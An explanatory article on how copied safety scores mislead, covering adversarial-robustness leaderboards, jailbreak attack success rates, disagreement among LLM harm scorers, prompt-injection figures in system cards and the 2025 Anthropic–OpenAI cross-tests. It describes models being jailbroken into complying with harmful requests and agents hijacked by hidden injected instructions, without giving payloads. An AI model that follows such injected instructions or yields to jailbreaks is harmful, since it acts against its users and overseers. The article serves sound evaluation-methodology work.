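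The usual baseline, a 2018 method that trains a classifier on deliberately altered images, had a published score of 47.0 but scored 44.0 when re-tested. Seven of the 25 defences had reported more than 47.0 but scored below 44.0 on the re-test, so each had looked better than the baseline but was actually worse.

### The robustness leaderboard in 2026

These defences are now old, but re-testing has continued. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned the suite into a public leaderboard whose maintainers test every model independently of its developers. They exclude three types of defence, including ones that behave randomly, because these tend to make the standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. Outsiders can contribute stronger attacks on a listed model, and if one lowers the model's score, the leaderboard shows the lower score in a separate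 "best known" column and uses it for the ranking.

In April 2026 RobustBench listed 98 defences for CIFAR-10, with a top score of 73.71 percent. The best model from the 2020 re-tests, which scored 59.53 percent, had fallen to 36th place. This upward trend is much more trustworthy than one drawn from the papers' own figures, because the maintainers measured nearly all the models the same way. They note seven exceptions that used a slightly smaller limit on pixel changes.

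Copying from the leaderboard can still produce the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, a defence called MeanSparse has the highest score under the standard suite, 75.28, but falls to 73.10 and second place under an attack adapted to it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used the 75.28 and named MeanSparse the most robust model. On CIFAR-100, a similar test with 100 categories, RobustBench gives MeanSparse 44.78 under the suite but a best known estimate of 42.25, just behind the leader's 42.66. Another defence on the CIFAR-10 list would be fifth by its suite score of 71.28, but is 16th by its best known estimate of 64.20. The most extreme case is k-winners-take-all, a 2020 defence whose paper reported 52.4 percent, while the suite gave 18.5 and a stronger test gave 7.4.

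The slip hardly affects Bunzel's main result on how much ordinary accuracy defended models lose. But that result also depends on copied scores, because Bunzel took the accuracy of undefended models from other sources. For 94 of the 184 defended models, the undefended reference model has a related design, not the same one. An earlier wrong reference score had made one defended model look 21 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart.

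Some papers still report scores from weaker tests beside those from AutoAttack, the standard one. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one training method scores 51.31 percent under a common weaker test and 42.43 percent under AutoAttack. The higher score would rank 72nd on the April 2026 list and the lower one 83rd. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a lighter version of AutoAttack that left out one of the four attacks and shortened others, which raised scores by about 0.5 points. It re-ran its baselines the same way, so its own comparison is fair. But ten of the 19 gaps between neighbors in RobustBench's top 20 are smaller than 0.5 points, so anyone who copies one of its scores into the leaderboard could easily rank the method wrongly.

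*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard attack suite is unrealistically strong, because simple programs can almost always detect the images it alters. If so, a low robust accuracy may exaggerate the danger to a real system that screens its inputs. The number should therefore be interpreted carefully in practice, but defences should still be compared under the same test.

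### What an attack success rate counts

The usual measure of a language model's safety is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests an attacker gets it to comply with. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates are meaningless. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and each test measures it accurately. The paper's examples mostly involve models from 2023 and 2024, but the same conditions apply to any model.

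One difference is the number of tries. In a published comparison on a Llama 2 model, a new attack scored 0.89 and an older one 0.31. The new attack had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the older one had a single response. If one try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent try succeeds with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1 percent for one try, 39 percent for 50 and 98 percent for 392. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests, with no attack, and counted a request as successful if any of 50 responses complied. Under one sampling setting, the success rate on a small Llama 2 model was 0.83. The best of 17 published attacks reached 0.88 on that model in another study, which used a different judge. That study reported a rate of 0.31 for plain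 requests because it gave them only one try.

The number of tries can also change which model looks safer. Suppose model A has a 2 percent chance of complying with any harmful request on each try, while model B always complies with a tenth of the requests and never with the rest. A's rate is 2 percent with one try per request and 64 percent with 50, while B's is 10 percent either way. No conversion factor can correct a copied rate for this, because the correction depends on how the successes are spread across requests.

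The choice of requests also affects the success rate. One study used 160 prompts that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues found that its adult category included questions such as how to use a dating app successfully. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. The study's reported success rate of over 0.80 on the political prompts for two OpenAI models is therefore weak evidence that the models were unsafe.

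Someone also has to decide whether each response is harmful, and this judge is usually another language model. If a model's true rate is α, the expected reported rate is

reported rate = (share of harmful responses the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless responses it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both produce harmful responses at a true rate of 0.50, and a judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. For the first model, the judge flags 76 percent of harmful responses and 16 percent of harmless ones, so the reported rate is 0.46. For the second, it flags 90 and 30 percent, so the reported rate is 0.60. The models are equally safe but appear 14 points apart. If a paper published the judge's error rates for each model, a reader could recover the true rate, which for the first model is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.50. Papers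 rarely publish them. This kind of error does occur in practice. One attack paper reports that its judges often mistook a particular safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

Response length also affects the rate. HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, found that measured success rates fell as the tested model wrote more tokens, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that judges may make different errors on long responses. Papers often define success ambiguously and leave the definition out of their released code, so someone who copies a rate may be unable to find out how it was calculated.

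### Five scorers, thirteen models

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much such choices change the results. They studied five benchmarks that take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, meaning the judge model together with its instructions and scale. They tested 13 open models with all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Four of the models were standard chat models, three had been modified to remove the tendency to refuse, and six were other popular modified versions.

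Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers saw the same answers. These are approximate unsafe rates for the prompts of the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark:

| Scorer | Share of responses rated unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | 45% |
| HarmEval | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's requires specific harmful details. If someone measured a new model with JailbreakBench's scorer and copied a rival model's figure from ForbiddenQuestions, the rival would look about eight times as dangerous, even if both models had given identical answers.

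Swapping the scorer changed unsafe rates more than swapping the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the difference suggestive.

Ranking the models removes differences in harshness between scorers, because a harsh scorer raises every model's rate. After dropping the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which barely distinguished between models, Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the models at the top and bottom mostly stayed there. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the three models with refusals removed were always among the four least safe. The models in the middle moved much more. For one model fine-tuned for finance, the best and worst of 20 rankings were nine positions apart. For a medical model and another finance model, they were six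 apart. These ranges exaggerate the typical movement, but the first finance model's rank still had a standard deviation of about 2.6 places, which is large for a list of 13.

Agreement also depended on the type of harm. Benchmarks ranked the models similarly on fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but agreed much less on privacy (0.29), political campaigning (0.37) and hate, harassment and violence (0.39). A privacy ranking copied from one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of the ranking on another.

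In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) tested whether the ranking on an established safety leaderboard carries over to new prompts on the same subject. They ranked 24 models on newly generated harmful requests and compared the result with the leaderboard's ranking. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings, was −0.016, so the leaderboard predicted the new order no better than chance. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3, scored 93 percent or more on the leaderboard but refused less than 70 percent of the new requests.

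Much of the disagreement came from averaging unlike tests. Seven of the leaderboard's nine safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other two check whether its output contains harmful language, and they favor models that answer at length. With only the seven refusal tests, tau rose to 0.67, but about one pair of models in six was still in reversed order. The new prompts were chosen partly because they separate models, so the gaps between models are probably larger than on ordinary requests.

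In the same study, two judge models gave nearly the same safety ranking, with a tau of 0.86 and no ranked model moving more than two places. This seems to conflict with Khan and Hadfield-Menell's result, but their scorers differed in the instructions and the definition of harm as well as the judge model. The most likely explanation is that the different definitions of harm caused most of the disagreement between their scorers. If so, anyone who copies a safety score from another paper should match the scoring instructions before the judge model.

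### Prompt injection figures in system cards

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document describing its safety tests. Few 2026 system cards, if any, seem to print a rival's published safety score beside the developer's own. One reason may be that companies disclose different things. VentureBeat compared what four companies published in spring 2026 about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document to take over an AI agent, and found no two disclosures alike. Anthropic reported results for four settings in which its agents work, and OpenAI for one. Google moved the subject into a separate safety framework, and Meta published no card for its closed model.

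Earlier cards also lacked comparable numbers that a rival could copy. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gives benchmark scores but does not show how the success rate changes with repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 describes improvements over previous models without giving absolute rates.

Journalists and buyers still compare companies' safety figures, and the comparisons can contradict each other. An earlier VentureBeat article reported that Anthropic's testing found 96 percent prevention when its model used tools, and that Fujitsu had found GPT-5 vulnerable to about 20 percent of tested injections. These figures suggest that Anthropic's model fails a fifth as often. But in spring 2026 Anthropic reported that attackers hijacked its newest model in a browser 31.5 percent of the time before safeguards engaged. Compared with the same 20 percent, that makes OpenAI's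 model look safer. Neither comparison is sound, because the figures come from different tests and partly from different models. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic's figure looks like a liability only because the other companies published nothing comparable. Copying figures in this way rewards companies for running easier tests or publishing less.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

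In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models instead of copying reported numbers, and published the results in August. The models, which included Claude Opus 4 and o3, are now several generations old, but the exercise is still a useful example of what re-running tests does and does not fix.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did slightly better than o3 at following the developer's instructions when a user pushed against them. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training. In one jailbreak test, Claude models matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes. On questions that tempt a model to make up facts, Claude models refused as much as 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and made up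 more. Whether Claude or OpenAI models look safer on that test depends on whether a refusal counts as a failure.

When OpenAI tested Claude alongside its own models, it said it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", partly because each company knows its own models much better. One test reused conversations that human testers had found by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI acknowledged that this helps explain Claude's lead on that test. Suppose two models each fail on 10 percent of all prompts, but their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of prompts that beat the first model, that model will fail nearly 100 percent of the time and the second about 10 percent. A table that copied the OpenAI models' and Claude's scores from OpenAI's test would have the same bias, even though one team ran every model.

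Some conclusions did not depend on who ran the tests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 was also the most robust of OpenAI's models in Anthropic's tests, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse.

### Which way the error runs

A copied score can make a system look safer or more dangerous, depending on how the original test differed from the new one:

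| The copied score comes from a test with | The copied system looks |
|---|---|
| Weaker attacks | Safer |
| Fewer tries per request | Safer |
| A scorer that requires specific harmful details | Safer |
| Harmless questions among the "harmful" prompts | More dangerous |
| A scorer that counts any answer as harmful | More dangerous |
| Prompts chosen because they beat that system | More dangerous |

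When a paper's own figure for an image defence is wrong, it nearly always makes the defence look safer than it is. A new defence that was tested properly therefore looks worse than it should beside figures copied from older papers. The opposite error occurs when researchers test their own defence weakly and copy its rivals' scores from RobustBench. This is more worrying because it favours a defence that may not work. For language models, the error has no usual direction, so readers have to check the testing protocols.

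### Do coarse thresholds tolerate small errors?

Claims about dangerous capabilities are less exposed to errors in copied numbers. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes developers' own tests, which compare a model's results with human scores and with levels that rule a capability in or out. Under its own framework, OpenAI treats GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. An error of a few points would change such a broad classification only if the true score were within a few points of the threshold. Forecasts of when a future model will cross a threshold are more sensitive to errors because forecasters infer the date from trends.

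The 25 CIFAR-10 defences allow a rough test of this reply. If a buyer had required a robust accuracy of at least 40 percent, 20 of the 25 would have passed on their published scores, but only 14 on the re-test. Sixteen of the defences had errors of less than 6 points, and only one of these went from passing to failing. The other five that did so had errors of 23 points or more. So the reply is correct about small errors, but most of the wrong decisions came from large ones, which the buyer could not have identified from the published scores.

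The human score used as the comparison in a threshold claim can also be copied from an earlier paper. If the experts in that paper had less time or no internet access, the model may appear to reach expert level too early, and if they had more help than the model, it may appear to do so too late.

Turning scores into a category also takes judgment. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, examines OpenAI's card for GPT-4o, which summarized mixed findings on persuasion with a single medium-risk label. Regulators leave much of this judgment to developers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardized protocols, and that California's SB 53 also emphasizes evaluation, but such frameworks often leave open what counts as valid evidence for a claim. They want developers to publish the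 full scoring setup, including the judge's version and instructions, and to show whether the conclusion holds under a different reasonable scorer, which should be easy for a model far from the threshold.
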